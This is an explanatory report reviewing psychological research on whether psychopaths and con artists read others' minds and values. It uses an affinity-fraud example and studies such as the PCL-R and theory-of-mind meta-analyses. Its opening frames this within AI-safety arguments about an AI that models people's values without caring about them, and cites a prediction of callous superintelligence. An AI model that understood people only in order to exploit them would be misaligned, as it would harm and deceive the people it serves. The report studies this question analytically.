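# Do psychopaths and con artists understand the values of the people they exploit?

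## What would it mean to understand another person's values?

A con artist learns what a stranger hopes for and sells him a false version of it. People with psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and impulsive antisocial conduct, can charm people they go on to harm. Psychologists have tried to measure what such people understand about other minds, and philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can understand a value that doesn't motivate them. Recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited psychopaths and con artists as proof that an instrumental predictor, an agent that models people only because accurate predictions serve its other goals, will learn what people value without coming to care about it.

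*Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of sociopaths (an everyday word for roughly the same people) to argue that lecturing someone on ethics does no good if neither morality nor empathy motivates him. Its second example is people who study evolutionary biology, who learn what process built them but don't respond by donating to every sperm or egg bank they can find. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites neuroimaging work to similar effect and describes psychopaths as good at inferring mental states but lacking the motivation to care. Even *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that doubts another step in the book's argument, grants that one can know what "honesty" means without any motivation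 to be honest.

Psychopaths and con artists could provide evidence on two questions: whether understanding can exist without caring, and how much understanding exploitation requires. People who cite these cases tend to shift from one question to the other.

A single person who understood a value and was indifferent to it would refute any theory that people always care about the values they understand, however rare such a person was. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong argues similarly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if even one human ever had a particular goal, however bizarre or pathological, then people able to build a human-level AI could build one with that goal.

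A swindler who empties a victim's account knew enough to do it, but that might have been very little. Judging how deeply swindlers understand their victims' values requires looking at what they know and what they get wrong.

A case of someone who understands a value without caring about it proves only that this is possible at that depth of understanding. If a con man grasps only that his victim likes flattery, he proves that someone can know that much and not care, which is consistent with the view that deeper understanding brings caring with it. The case also has to show clearly that the same person both understands a particular value and is indifferent to it. Even then, a single case doesn't show how likely this combination is. Armstrong claims only that agents with more or less any goal can exist, but *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) makes the far stronger prediction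 that artificial superintelligence will be callous by default, which needs separate arguments.

### Empathy, concern and theory of mind

A widow in her seventies gives a tenth of her pension to her church. Her husband left her some savings, and a man from the same congregation wants to steal them. (Fraud by someone who belongs to the victim's community, or pretends to, is called affinity fraud.) The man sits down next to her after the service and notices that she still sets out a second cup for her husband.

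Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, whether or not one shares the feeling. He uses it if he infers from the cups that she is lonely. Affective empathy is feeling something of what the other person feels, as he would if some of her sadness came over him too. Empathic concern is caring about the other person's welfare, and of the three, only this would give him a reason to leave her savings alone.

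Researchers disagree about how to classify concern. *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* lists it as a third component of empathy, beside the cognitive and affective ones. *Impact of Aging on Empathy* places it under emotional empathy, and *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations* counts it among the constructs related to affective empathy. The three-way division is safer for questions about exploitation, because sharing someone's feeling and caring about them do not always occur together. A man might feel the widow's grief, find it unpleasant, and move to another table without helping her.

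Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. It overlaps with cognitive empathy, and psychologists usually measure it with tasks. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, point out that the term "affective theory of mind" can mislead, because it means working out what someone feels, not sharing that feeling. A fraudster could be excellent at affective theory of mind and have no affective empathy.

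### Psychopathy and its measurement

The modern picture of psychopathy owes much to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who separated it from crime in the 1940s. According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), Cleckley looked for a lack of emotion (no remorse, shame or capacity for love) behind superficial charm, good intelligence and an outward appearance of normality. In his view, many criminals are not psychopaths, and some psychopaths never commit a crime.

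Robert Hare built on Cleckley's description to make the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which most prison research now uses. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the files, and scores each of 20 items 0 (not present), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), for a total between 0 and 40. The items fall into four facets, and the facets into two factors. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) lists them as follows.

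| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1, core personality traits | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation and deceit |
| 1, core personality traits | Affective | lack of remorse and guilt; shallow affect; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| 2, social deviance | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals |
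| 2, social deviance | Antisocial | poor behavioural control; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

The two factors together contain 18 items. The other two items, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, count only towards the total score. Factor 1 therefore has a maximum of 16 points and Factor 2 a maximum of 20, as *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* reports. Researchers in North America usually classify a person as a psychopath at 30 points or more, and researchers in Europe often do so at 25 or more.

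A con artist need not be a psychopath, and someone a study labels a psychopath is not necessarily indifferent to others. A disciplined, charming, remorseless fraudster with full marks on Factor 1 and zero on everything else would score 16, far below either cut-off. A man with zero on all four affective items could still score 32 if he had full marks on everything else. Such lopsided scores are rare, since the traits tend to go together.

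Some psychologists would remove the criminal items from Hare's checklist. Song and colleagues report that Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke regard antisocial conduct as a likely consequence of psychopathy rather than part of it, because acts such as crimes are different from traits such as callousness. The checklist was developed in prisons, and Sanz-García and colleagues note that it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did.

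Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults from outside prisons and clinics and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%. Prevalence ranged from 0 to 21% across the samples and depended heavily on the instrument. It was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires. For prisoners, the same review puts prevalence at roughly 15 to 25% of men and 10 to 12% of women. These figures also depend on the cut-off score. In *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality*, a study of Spanish prison inmates, 13.7% counted as psychopathic at a cut-off of 30 points and 39.2% at 25. The average male prisoner scores well below both cut-offs; *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites a mean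 of 18 for German-speaking prisons.

Most prisoners are therefore not psychopaths, and neither are most prisoners diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder. Psychiatrists base that diagnosis largely on a long record of rule-breaking, impulsivity and aggression. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 50 and 66% of male prisoners meet the criteria, and it distinguishes this hot-headed group from the charming, callous one. We may therefore learn little about manipulators from a study of "antisocial" offenders.

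Outside prisons, researchers often work with the dark triad, a group of three personality traits: narcissism (grandiosity and a hunger for admiration), Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) and psychopathy. The participants are ordinary members of the public, who normally rate themselves on a questionnaire, without the interviewer and police file used for a PCL-R classification. Someone who scores high on these traits may fall far below 30 points on Hare's checklist. The results may be no less useful here, since the man in the widow's church, who has waited months for his moment, sounds more Machiavellian than impulsive.

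### Four levels of understanding a value

In this report, a value is something a person treats as worth wanting, protecting or living by. Values outlast moods and compete with one another, so "he understands her values" can mean that he knows a great deal about them or almost nothing. The four levels of understanding below were devised for this report and are not an established scale or one that psychologists have validated.

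1. Knowing what moves a person.
2. Predicting what she chooses when her values conflict.
3. Knowing why something matters to her well enough to judge new cases as she would.
4. Knowing what she would still endorse after reflection.

At the first level, the fraudster needs to know that the church matters to the widow and that she trusts the people in it. He can learn this by watching what she puts in the collection plate. He may also learn that she worries about her granddaughter's college fees. He does not need to know how she ranks these concerns, where they came from or what it is like to have them.

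Suppose next that she promised her husband never to touch the savings. Her wish to help the church now conflicts with the promise, and the fraudster would like to know which she will put first. This is level two, and he can hardly get the money without some of it, but he can reduce how much he needs. He can remove the conflict by telling her that the "fund" is perfectly safe, that it pays for her granddaughter's fees, and that a share of the profit goes to the mission, so that signing seems to serve all her values. He can try one pitch, watch her face, and try another. Or he can give up on her and approach someone else at the church. If he has forty possible victims and needs only three to say yes, he can be wrong about most people most of the time, whereas someone who had to look after the widow's affairs would need to be right about her far more often.

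Level three is understanding her reasons for giving. She might give because she believes God commands a tithe, out of gratitude to the women who sat with her after the funeral, or because her husband was a deacon there and the building reminds her of him. For any of these reasons, she would put the same banknote in the plate on Sunday. Suppose the congregation splits, and the pastor leaves to found a new church across town and the women go with him. If she gives out of gratitude, she will follow the women. If she gives for her husband's sake, she will stay with the building. If she gives because God commands it, she may decide that either church will do. Someone who knows only her habit of giving has to guess which she will choose.

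A fraudster doesn't need this depth of understanding for one quick theft. A long fraud may require it, because events he did not plan for are likely to come up. If the pastor warns the congregation against private investment schemes, whether the victim listens to the pastor or to her friend could depend on why the church matters to her. So exploitation plausibly requires more understanding the longer it lasts and the less the fraudster controls the situation, though this is a guess that needs evidence.

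Level four is what she would still endorse if she had the facts, time to think, and people she trusted to talk it over with. She might decide that a tenth was too much for a pensioner, or that she ought to have given more. She may not know herself, and philosophers dispute whether such questions always have one answer. The fraudster doesn't need to understand level four. He does need to know that she would refuse if she saw the whole scheme, but he can infer that from knowing that it is a fraud and that she doesn't want to be robbed. His deadline ("the fund closes on Friday") and his request that she keep it between the two of them serve to stop her from thinking it over or discussing it with people she trusts.

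Caring about someone does not by itself bring a higher level of understanding. The widow's son may love her and still press her to sell the house, because he has never understood what it means to her. He has empathic concern but perhaps only a level-one understanding of her values, and the fraudster could know her better than he does. It is harder to tell whether someone can reach level three without caring. A theft that succeeds with only level-one or level-two understanding doesn't show whether this is possible.

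### What the psychological tests leave out

Most of the evidence on how well exploitative people read others comes from tests that never mention values or that cover them only in the simplest form. In a typical task, the participant looks at a photograph and picks which of four words best describes what the person is feeling. Other tasks test beliefs. In the classic false-belief task, Sally puts a ball in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the participant has to say where Sally will look. Chang and colleagues also describe harder, "second-order" versions, in which the participant has to track what one character thinks about another's thoughts or feelings. Some tasks do involve goals and intentions, and some cartoon items are about whether a character loves an object, which is an easy version of level one.

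These skills help a deceiver. To lie, he has to keep someone else's false belief in mind, and if he can see unease in the widow's face, he knows when to stop pushing. But he could get full marks on both kinds of task and have no idea what the church means to her. He could also score poorly and still find out, because he can ask her, and lonely people often answer at length.

It is not even clear that the tests measure what they are named for. Critics of the widely used Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which participants match words to photographs of eyes, say it measures emotion recognition more than theory of mind. For part of their analysis, Song and colleagues use a stricter standard from François Quesque and Yves Rossetti, under which a task measures theory of mind only if participants must represent a mental state and distinguish the other person's state from their own. *When Does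 a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues' 2025 review of 66 studies, reports that many of the empathy tools were of varying or unknown validity. This is one reason researchers still dispute whether psychopathy involves an empathy deficit at all.

So a study showing that someone reads a person's feelings and beliefs accurately supports the claim that he understands what she values only with further argument. In a direct test of level three, the participant would get to know a real person, then predict her verdict on cases new to both of them, such as the split congregation. Researchers would have to score the predictions against her own verdicts.

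## Can people with psychopathy tell what others think and feel?

According to the textbook view, people with psychopathy have intact cognitive empathy but reduced affective empathy. A psychopath conning a widow would see her grief as clearly as her friends do but feel none of it. The psychologist James Blair has long defended a version of this view, and people who cite psychopaths as proof that someone can understand others without caring about them usually assume it is true.

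People with more psychopathic traits do slightly worse on tests of cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others think and feel, but the difference is so small that many of them do better than the average person. The evidence that they have less affective empathy, which means feeling what others feel, depends heavily on questionnaires. A 2025 review of studies that used Hare's checklist found little sign of a deficit in either kind of empathy.

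### The tests behind the textbook picture

In 1996, Blair and colleagues compared 25 offenders who counted as psychopathic on the PCL-R with 25 who did not. In the story task, the participant reads about a character who says something that isn't literally true, then explains why the character said it. For example, a girl who was hoping for a bicycle might unwrap a jumper her grandmother has knitted and say it is just what she wanted. The participant gets the mark for answering that she doesn't want to hurt her grandmother, but not for answering that she likes jumpers. The psychopathic offenders did about as well as the others.

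In 2003, Richell and colleagues gave the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test to 19 psychopathic men and 18 other men. Each question has four words to choose from, such as "playful", "comforting", "irritated" and "bored". Again, the psychopathic men did about as well as the others.

Other researchers have used the faux pas task, which is harder. Suppose a wedding guest tells a woman that the cake is dry, not knowing that she baked it. The participant has to say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, why they shouldn't have said it, whether the guest knew who baked the cake, and how the woman felt. To answer correctly, the participant must keep what he knows separate from what the guest knows and see that the remark hurt her. The faux pas task is closer to what a deceiver has to do than the Eyes Test is.

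Blair's and Richell's results are the main source of the claim that psychopaths can tell what others think and feel as well as other people can. The two studies would probably have detected a large deficit, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed a small one.

### The size of the average deficit

To look for a small deficit, Song and colleagues pooled 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. They counted only tasks with right and wrong answers, and they left out tests of naming basic facial expressions. The correlation between psychopathic traits and performance was −0.126, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.168 to −0.083. (A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that performance fell in perfect step with psychopathic traits.)

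Psychopathic traits statistically account for about 1.6% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation). If psychopathic traits and performance jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, 46% of people above the median in psychopathic traits would beat the median on the task (1/2 + arcsin(r)/π), compared with 54% of people below the median in those traits. On the same assumptions, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathic traits, higher than about 98% of people, would still have about a 40% chance of beating the median on the task.

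Several common psychiatric conditions are associated with larger deficits than psychopathy is. Song and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found correlations, ignoring the sign, of about 0.5 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

They also checked whether the deficit depended on the kind of task, trait or participant.

| What differed | Correlations | Was the difference significant? |
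|---|---|---|
| Content of the task | thoughts and beliefs −0.146; feelings −0.118 | No |
| Eyes Test or another task | Eyes Test −0.134; others −0.122 | No |
| Quesque and Rossetti's stricter definition of theory of mind | tasks that meet it −0.112; tasks that don't −0.135 | No |
| Kind of psychopathic trait | interpersonal and affective −0.130; lifestyle and antisocial −0.112 | Yes (p = .037) |
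| Way of measuring psychopathy | clinician's rating −0.123; questionnaire −0.129 | No |
| Where participants came from | prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions −0.107; community −0.170 | No |

The deficit in the first row appears even on tasks about thoughts and beliefs. This counts against a common refinement of the textbook picture, that psychopathic people have trouble working out feelings but not thoughts. Song and colleagues therefore question whether psychopathic people manipulate others by understanding them unusually well. They suggest that psychopathic people may rely on assumptions about what others think, or on shallow flattery that requires no real understanding of the target. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the tasks involved manipulating anyone. But it would fit the fraudster with forty possible victims, who can succeed despite being wrong about most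 of them.

Someone can fail an item on the Eyes Test because he doesn't know the word "despondent", and he can pass without considering what the person in the photograph is thinking about. Richell's result is therefore weak evidence about whether psychopathic men can work out another person's beliefs. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the 2025 review by Larsen and colleagues, a recent large-scale review raised further concerns about the test's validity. These doubts make little difference to the pooled estimate, because the Eyes Test and the other tasks gave nearly the same correlation (second and third rows).

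The results varied a lot around the average, and about 79% of that variation reflected real differences rather than sampling error. The deficit may therefore be absent on some tasks or in some groups and considerably larger in others.

### Does the result hold for prisoners?

When Song and colleagues analysed only the studies from prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = .106). This does not show that people with the most severe psychopathy have no deficit, because the confidence interval (−0.237 to 0.023) is compatible both with no deficit and with one almost twice the overall average. The institutional studies also covered varied groups, and the largest sample consisted of 342 adolescents in psychiatric care, who are a poor guide to adult con artists.

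Studies in which a clinician rated psychopathy did show a significant deficit. But some of them compared psychopathic offenders with people outside prison, and those groups are likely to also differ in schooling, drug use and much else. Comparing psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners is more informative.

Most of the studies were also too small to detect the deficit reliably. Song and colleagues estimated that the median study's statistical power (its chance of detecting an effect that exists) was 21.8% for a correlation of −0.126. Blair's study of 50 offenders had roughly this much power, and Richell's had slightly less. Reaching 80% power would require about 388 participants, and only five of the 42 studies had that many. All five used community samples, and they supplied just over half of the participants in the review. So the pooled figure largely reflects members of the public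 who vary in psychopathic traits, few of whom would reach 30 points on Hare's checklist.

*The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (Flórez and colleagues, 2022) was the largest study in the review to use that checklist. It gave the Eyes Test to 204 inmates of a Spanish prison and found no clear connection between psychopathy and performance. But even a study of this size had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an average-sized deficit.

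### Reading emotion in filmed people

Brook and Kosson (2013) wanted a test closer to a real encounter than photographs of eyes or stories about characters, so they showed imprisoned men videotapes of people describing an emotional time in their lives and asked them to name the emotion. Song and colleagues give the number of participants as 103. Michels reports in *Criminals with psychopathy show impaired cognitive empathy* that men with higher PCL-R scores were less accurate.

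Michels also describes how earlier results had varied with the materials. In studies that used single photographs of faces, psychopathic participants made about as many mistakes as others, though their mistakes clustered on particular expressions. When an expression gradually became stronger over a series of pictures, they usually did worse overall. They showed no deficit on simple stories. Brook and Kosson thought the amount of information might explain the pattern, since someone watching a film has to combine the words, the voice and the face as they change. Alternatively, the simple stories may have been too easy. If nearly everyone knows why the girl praised the jumper, the task can't distinguish people who are good at reading minds from those who are mediocre at it.

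This result counts against the textbook picture, because the task where psychopathic men did worse is the one that most resembles a conversation. But naming an emotion on film is different from dealing with someone in person. The prisoners couldn't ask questions or try something and see how the speaker reacted, as the man at the church can with the widow. They also had no particular reason to try hard, and some researchers think people with psychopathy consider other minds mainly when they have something to gain.

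In Brook and Kosson's study, errors in reading others were more closely linked to the lifestyle and antisocial features of psychopathy (impulsivity, irresponsibility and a history of rule-breaking) than to the interpersonal and affective features. If that is right, the men who misread others were mainly the reckless ones, and a patient, charming manipulator might have no deficit.

Campos, Pasion and colleagues found something similar in a much larger 2022 meta-analysis of 477 records and 142,692 people. Samples higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower in affective empathy and 0.22 lower in cognitive empathy (measured as Hedges' g). Antisocial groups showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.43 lower in cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower in affective empathy. So difficulty reading others seems more closely linked to antisocial conduct, and reduced feeling for others more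 closely linked to psychopathy.

Their cognitive figure for psychopathy also agrees well with Song's, since a gap of 0.22 standard deviations between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about −0.11. But the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two reviews probably share some studies, and a pool of 142,692 people presumably includes a lot of questionnaire data.

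Song and colleagues compared traits and found the opposite, a slightly larger deficit for interpersonal and affective traits. The correlations for the two groups of traits differed by less than 0.02, and the categories were broad. The interpersonal and affective category included callous-unemotional traits in children and boldness in adults, as well as Factor 1 of the PCL-R. The comparison is too weak to show that charming, callous people read others worse than reckless people do, but it is evidence against the idea that charming, callous people read others better than average.

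### What people say about their own empathy

Much of the research on empathy in psychopathy uses questionnaires rather than tasks. In one of the largest studies of prisoners, *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) assessed 804 men in American prisons with the PCL-R. The men also completed the perspective-taking and empathic concern scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used questionnaire. For each scale, they rated how well seven statements described them, giving a total between 0 and 28.

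The researchers compared 178 men who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 289 who scored 20 or less. The highly psychopathic men rated themselves lower on both perspective-taking and empathic concern, with a larger gap in empathic concern. When the researchers adjusted each comparison for the other scale, the gap in concern remained, but the gap in perspective-taking was no longer significant. Across the whole sample, Factor 1 had a distinct negative relationship with concern, and Factor 2 with perspective-taking. This matches Brook and Kosson's finding about errors, though here the men rated themselves.

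The perspective-taking scale measures what its creator called the "tendency to spontaneously adopt the psychological point of view of others", not how well people understand them. The result therefore doesn't confirm that psychopaths understand others and just don't care. A fraudster who could work out exactly what his victims think, but rarely thinks about anyone else, should give himself a low score. A kind man should give himself a high score if he constantly imagines how others feel, even if he always gets it wrong.

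People may also misjudge their own empathy or lie about it, and pathological lying is an item on Hare's checklist. But someone trying to make a good impression would presumably claim more concern than he has, which would shrink the gap between the groups. The highly psychopathic men still reported less concern, so this kind of lying can't explain the result. Radecki's study is reasonable evidence that such men care less about others, or at least see themselves that way. It provides hardly any evidence about how well they can tell what others think and feel.

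Radecki and colleagues also scanned the men's brains. The thickness and surface area of the cortex were related to psychopathy scores but not to either empathy scale, so these scans don't show a structural basis for the lack of concern.

Mullins-Nelson, Salekin and Leistico used several instruments in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Perspective-Taking Ability in a Community Sample*, including the Interpersonal Reactivity Index and a test of how accurately people read nonverbal signals. Across the instruments, psychopathy, treated as a single trait, had a negligible correlation with perspective-taking. This is about what one would expect if the real correlation were near Song's estimate.

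Studies of responses to pain bear more directly on affective empathy. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) summarises a 2025 review by Alshukri and colleagues of studies in the general population. The summary links psychopathic traits to higher pain tolerance and weaker brain responses to other people's pain. It suggests that people with these traits may therefore not fully appreciate the harm they do. If so, a lack of feeling could limit understanding as well as motivation. Someone who is less bothered by pain might know that a blow hurts but underestimate how much. However, results have been inconsistent, and a weaker brain response doesn't show that someone has misjudged how much another person suffers. A direct test would compare participants' estimates of another person's pain with that person's own rating.

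### A review that found little evidence of any deficit

Larsen and colleagues reject the claims that psychopathic people are worse at reading others and that they feel less for them. They reviewed studies published between 1980 and 2023 that used versions of Hare's checklist, including both empathy measures and tests of recognising emotions. Palo Alto University reports that the 66 studies had 5,711 participants and produced 1,672 results, of which 1,490 (89%) were not statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people with high checklist scores differ from others in their capacity for empathy.

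They counted significant results instead of averaging the effects because the studies were so badly reported. More than a third lacked statistics needed for a meta-analysis, and more than a fifth of all test results were not reported at all. They estimated that around half the results in a meta-analysis would have been missing or filled in from incomplete information. That is a good reason to distrust an average, but counting is also seriously flawed because it ignores the size and direction of each result. Suppose ten studies of 87 people each found a correlation of −0.15. None would be significant alone, so the count would show ten failures to find a deficit, even though the pooled results would be strong evidence of a small one.

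A rough calculation suggests that we should expect a large majority of null results whether the deficit is zero or merely small, so we can conclude little from the 89% figure. If there were no real effects and researchers reported everything, about 5% of results would be significant by chance, compared with the 11% that Larsen and colleagues found. The studies had about 87 participants each on average. If every result came from a sample of that size, about 21% would be significant with a true correlation of −0.126, and 11% with a true correlation of about −0.08. These estimates are rough because the average study contributed 25 results, many of them overlapping, and studies varied in size.

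Low power doesn't fully explain the review's null results, though. If a real deficit existed and small studies were missing it, studies with more power should find it more often. But Larsen and colleagues found that 89.3% of results were null in high-powered studies, compared with 81.5% in low-powered ones. They suspect false positives, and they say flexible analysis seems to have driven the significant results. For example, researchers with a small sample might analyse it in several ways and publish the analysis that gave a significant result.

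How much this comparison counts against a small deficit depends on what "high-powered" means. A study of 100 people has about an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only about a 24% chance of detecting one of 0.126, the size of the deficit Song estimated. A study could therefore be high-powered by ordinary standards and still miss a deficit that small. Even so, significant results should not be rarer in studies with more power, and the fact that they were is a reason to suspect that some of the positive findings are spurious. But when Song used a standard method to fill in results that seemed to be missing from the literature, the estimated deficit grew from −0.126 to −0.164. Nobody appears to have published a reply to Larsen's review that would settle the disagreement.

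The review also raises a problem with the label "psychopath". Lack of empathy is one of the items on Hare's checklist, so a clinician who gives a prisoner a high score has often already judged him to lack it. If such prisoners then do as well as others on empathy tests, either the tests miss something or the clinicians are wrong. Larsen and colleagues point out that clinicians find remorse and empathy hard to score reliably. This weakens the claim, in the argument from psychopaths, that they don't care about other people, since a high checklist score doesn't prove indifference. Radecki's later result, based on self-ratings, suggests that highly psychopathic prisoners do care less on average, but it doesn't show that any particular prisoner does.

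### How much mind-reading the evidence supports

In the general population, the best estimate from these studies is that psychopathy goes with a small average deficit in telling what others think and feel. Among prisoners with high checklist scores, the deficit could be zero or about twice that size. People with psychopathy do notice that others have feelings, so a failure to notice does not explain their callousness. The studies also show no sign that they are exceptionally good at reading people.

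A small average deficit doesn't rule out that someone can read another person's thoughts and feelings without caring about them. One clear case would be enough to show this, and the correlations are so weak that many people high in psychopathy must read others at least as well as the average person does. But the studies don't quite provide such a case, because they report averages and correlations for groups. A researcher would have to identify individuals who did well on demanding tasks and then show, with better evidence than a checklist score or a questionnaire, that they were indifferent to the people they had read.

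Even such a person would have shown only that he could read thoughts and feelings, because none of these tasks tests whether he understands other people's values. A participant can explain why the girl praised the jumper without having to say whether she would give up the bicycle to spare her grandmother's feelings.

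## Do people with psychopathy consider others' minds only when it serves them?

In the story task, the Eyes Test and the faux pas task, a researcher asks the participant what somebody thinks or feels, but in ordinary life nobody prompts him to consider this. A man who could explain why the widow sets out a second cup might sit next to her every Sunday and never wonder about it. He would be able to take her perspective but wouldn't do it spontaneously, meaning without an instruction or some purpose of his own.

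If psychopathy mainly reduces spontaneous perspective-taking, that could explain why people with psychopathy do almost as well as others on theory-of-mind tests and yet act as if nobody else had thoughts or feelings. One experiment with prisoners and several brain-imaging studies support this idea, though critics dispute what the experiment measured and the imaging results conflict. In all of these studies, participants took another person's perspective because a researcher told them to, not because they stood to gain. The studies therefore didn't test whether people with psychopathy consider others' minds when it serves them, and that claim remains a guess about how they behave outside the laboratory.

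### The dot task

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested 106 men in a high-security prison. They scored the men on the PCL-R and gave them a computer task from Samson and colleagues (2010). Each picture in the task shows a room with dots on the walls and a computer-drawn figure, or avatar, facing one wall. The participant sees every dot, but the avatar can't see any dots behind him. The computer tells the participant whether to judge his own view or the avatar's and shows him a number. He then answers as fast as he can whether that number matches the dots visible from that view.

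With two dots in the room, there are four kinds of trial.

| Whose view the participant judges | Where the dots are | Correct number | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own | Both in front of the avatar | 2 | Faster |
| His own | One in front, one behind | 2 | Slower |
| The avatar's | Both in front of the avatar | 2 | Faster |
| The avatar's | One in front, one behind | 1 | Slower |

The slowdown in the last row is egocentric interference. The participant sees two dots himself, which makes it harder to answer "one" for the avatar. In the second row, the participant only has to report how many dots he sees himself, but most people still take longer when the avatar sees a different number. Psychologists call this altercentric interference and often take it as a sign that people register what someone else can see even when they have no reason to.

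Each kind of interference is a difference between two response times, so a man doesn't score high just because he is slow at everything.

Men with higher PCL-R scores were less distracted by the avatar's view when judging their own (altercentric interference), but about as distracted as the others by their own view when judging the avatar's (egocentric interference). The highly psychopathic men could still report the avatar's view when the task required it. Being less distracted by the avatar's view helped them do the task, but Drayton and colleagues interpret it as a deficit in automatic theory of mind. In Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers compares the normal response to that of someone speaking to a class, who can't help noticing when a student yawns or rolls their eyes.

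The men with the weakest altercentric interference also tended to have more assault charges. This is only a correlation, and it concerns violence rather than fraud. It is also hard to interpret because a criminal record and poor behavioural control raise a person's PCL-R score.

Narrow attention might produce the same results. A man who ignores anything irrelevant to his current task would ignore the avatar when judging his own view, even if he had no particular difficulty with other minds. He would find his own view harder to ignore because the dots are right in front of him.

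### Could an arrow do the same?

The main objection to the dot task is that the avatar might work like a signpost. His face and body point at one wall, which might draw the participant's attention there and make dots on the other side take longer to count. In 2014, Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow, which can't see anything, and found a similar slowdown.

Some of the evidence for this objection comes from Laurie Santos, one of Drayton's co-authors. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) developed a more sensitive measure and found that both kinds of interference were equally strong in social and non-social conditions. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* bases the conclusion in its title on tests of adults, schoolchildren and children who had recently gained their sight.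 In *Submentalising*, Gardner and Thorn (2024) argue that general attention processes explain spontaneous perspective-taking, and name Drayton's experiment among the studies whose validity is in question.

Defenders can reply that an arrow is a bad control because people draw arrows to show others where to look, so a participant may treat one as a sign of somebody's intention. *Beyond avatars and arrows* therefore used an unfamiliar figure with no features of an agent. The interference still appeared, which makes it harder to explain as a response to a familiar symbol. This doesn't show that participants were reading a mind, however.

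*Does interference between self and other perspectives in theory of mind tasks* answers a related objection, that altercentric interference depends only on how well someone can suppress distractions. The size of the interference was unrelated to performance on the tests of executive function (mental control). According to the paper, this result doesn't prove that participants were taking the avatar's perspective. The result also doesn't answer the arrow objection, since the avatar could direct attention regardless of a person's self-control.

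Even if the objection is right and the avatar only directs attention, Drayton's result might still matter, because highly psychopathic men could be less likely than others to follow another person's gaze. They would then miss some clues to what people care about. The little evidence available doesn't support this explanation. A study of 65 men from the general population found no significant association between psychopathic traits, measured by two questionnaires, and how strongly either faces or arrows drew the men's attention. The sample was small and may have included few men with high levels of those traits.

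A better test would compare avatars and arrows directly in people who differ in psychopathy. Jones and Waller (2020), in *Investigating the Operationalization of Spontaneous Perspective-Taking*, describe such a study, with 440 participants recruited online in the United States. Each participant did the task with either an arrow or an avatar, so that one version couldn't affect performance on the other, and the avatar matched the participant's race and gender. Jones and Waller predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would show less interference from the avatar but not from the arrow. Less interference from both would presumably reflect attention in general, not a lack of interest in other people. Their poster doesn't report results.

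Even a clear result would concern only a very simple kind of perspective-taking. Someone can know that a man can't see a dot behind him without knowing what he believes, let alone what he values. In *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, Jones tells a questioner that the test doesn't predict empathic ability.

### Responses to other people's pain

Meffert and colleagues (2013) studied spontaneous responses differently, by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. The participants watched short clips of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, the researchers first asked them to watch the clips as they would watch one of their favourite films, and later to try to feel with the people in the clips. In a third part, the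 participants experienced similar touches themselves, which showed the researchers which brain regions respond to being touched in these ways.

When the psychopathic offenders simply watched, those regions responded less strongly than in the other participants. When the researchers told everyone to empathize with the people on screen, the difference between the groups was much smaller. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, said in The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* that psychopathic criminals have a "switch" for empathy that seems to be off by default.

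This result is mostly about affective empathy, since participants were told to share a feeling, not to work out what it was. Chang and colleagues nevertheless treat it as evidence about affective theory of mind, but warn that this is somewhat speculative because the findings are purely neural. Even a normal brain response wouldn't show that a man knows or cares what the other person feels.

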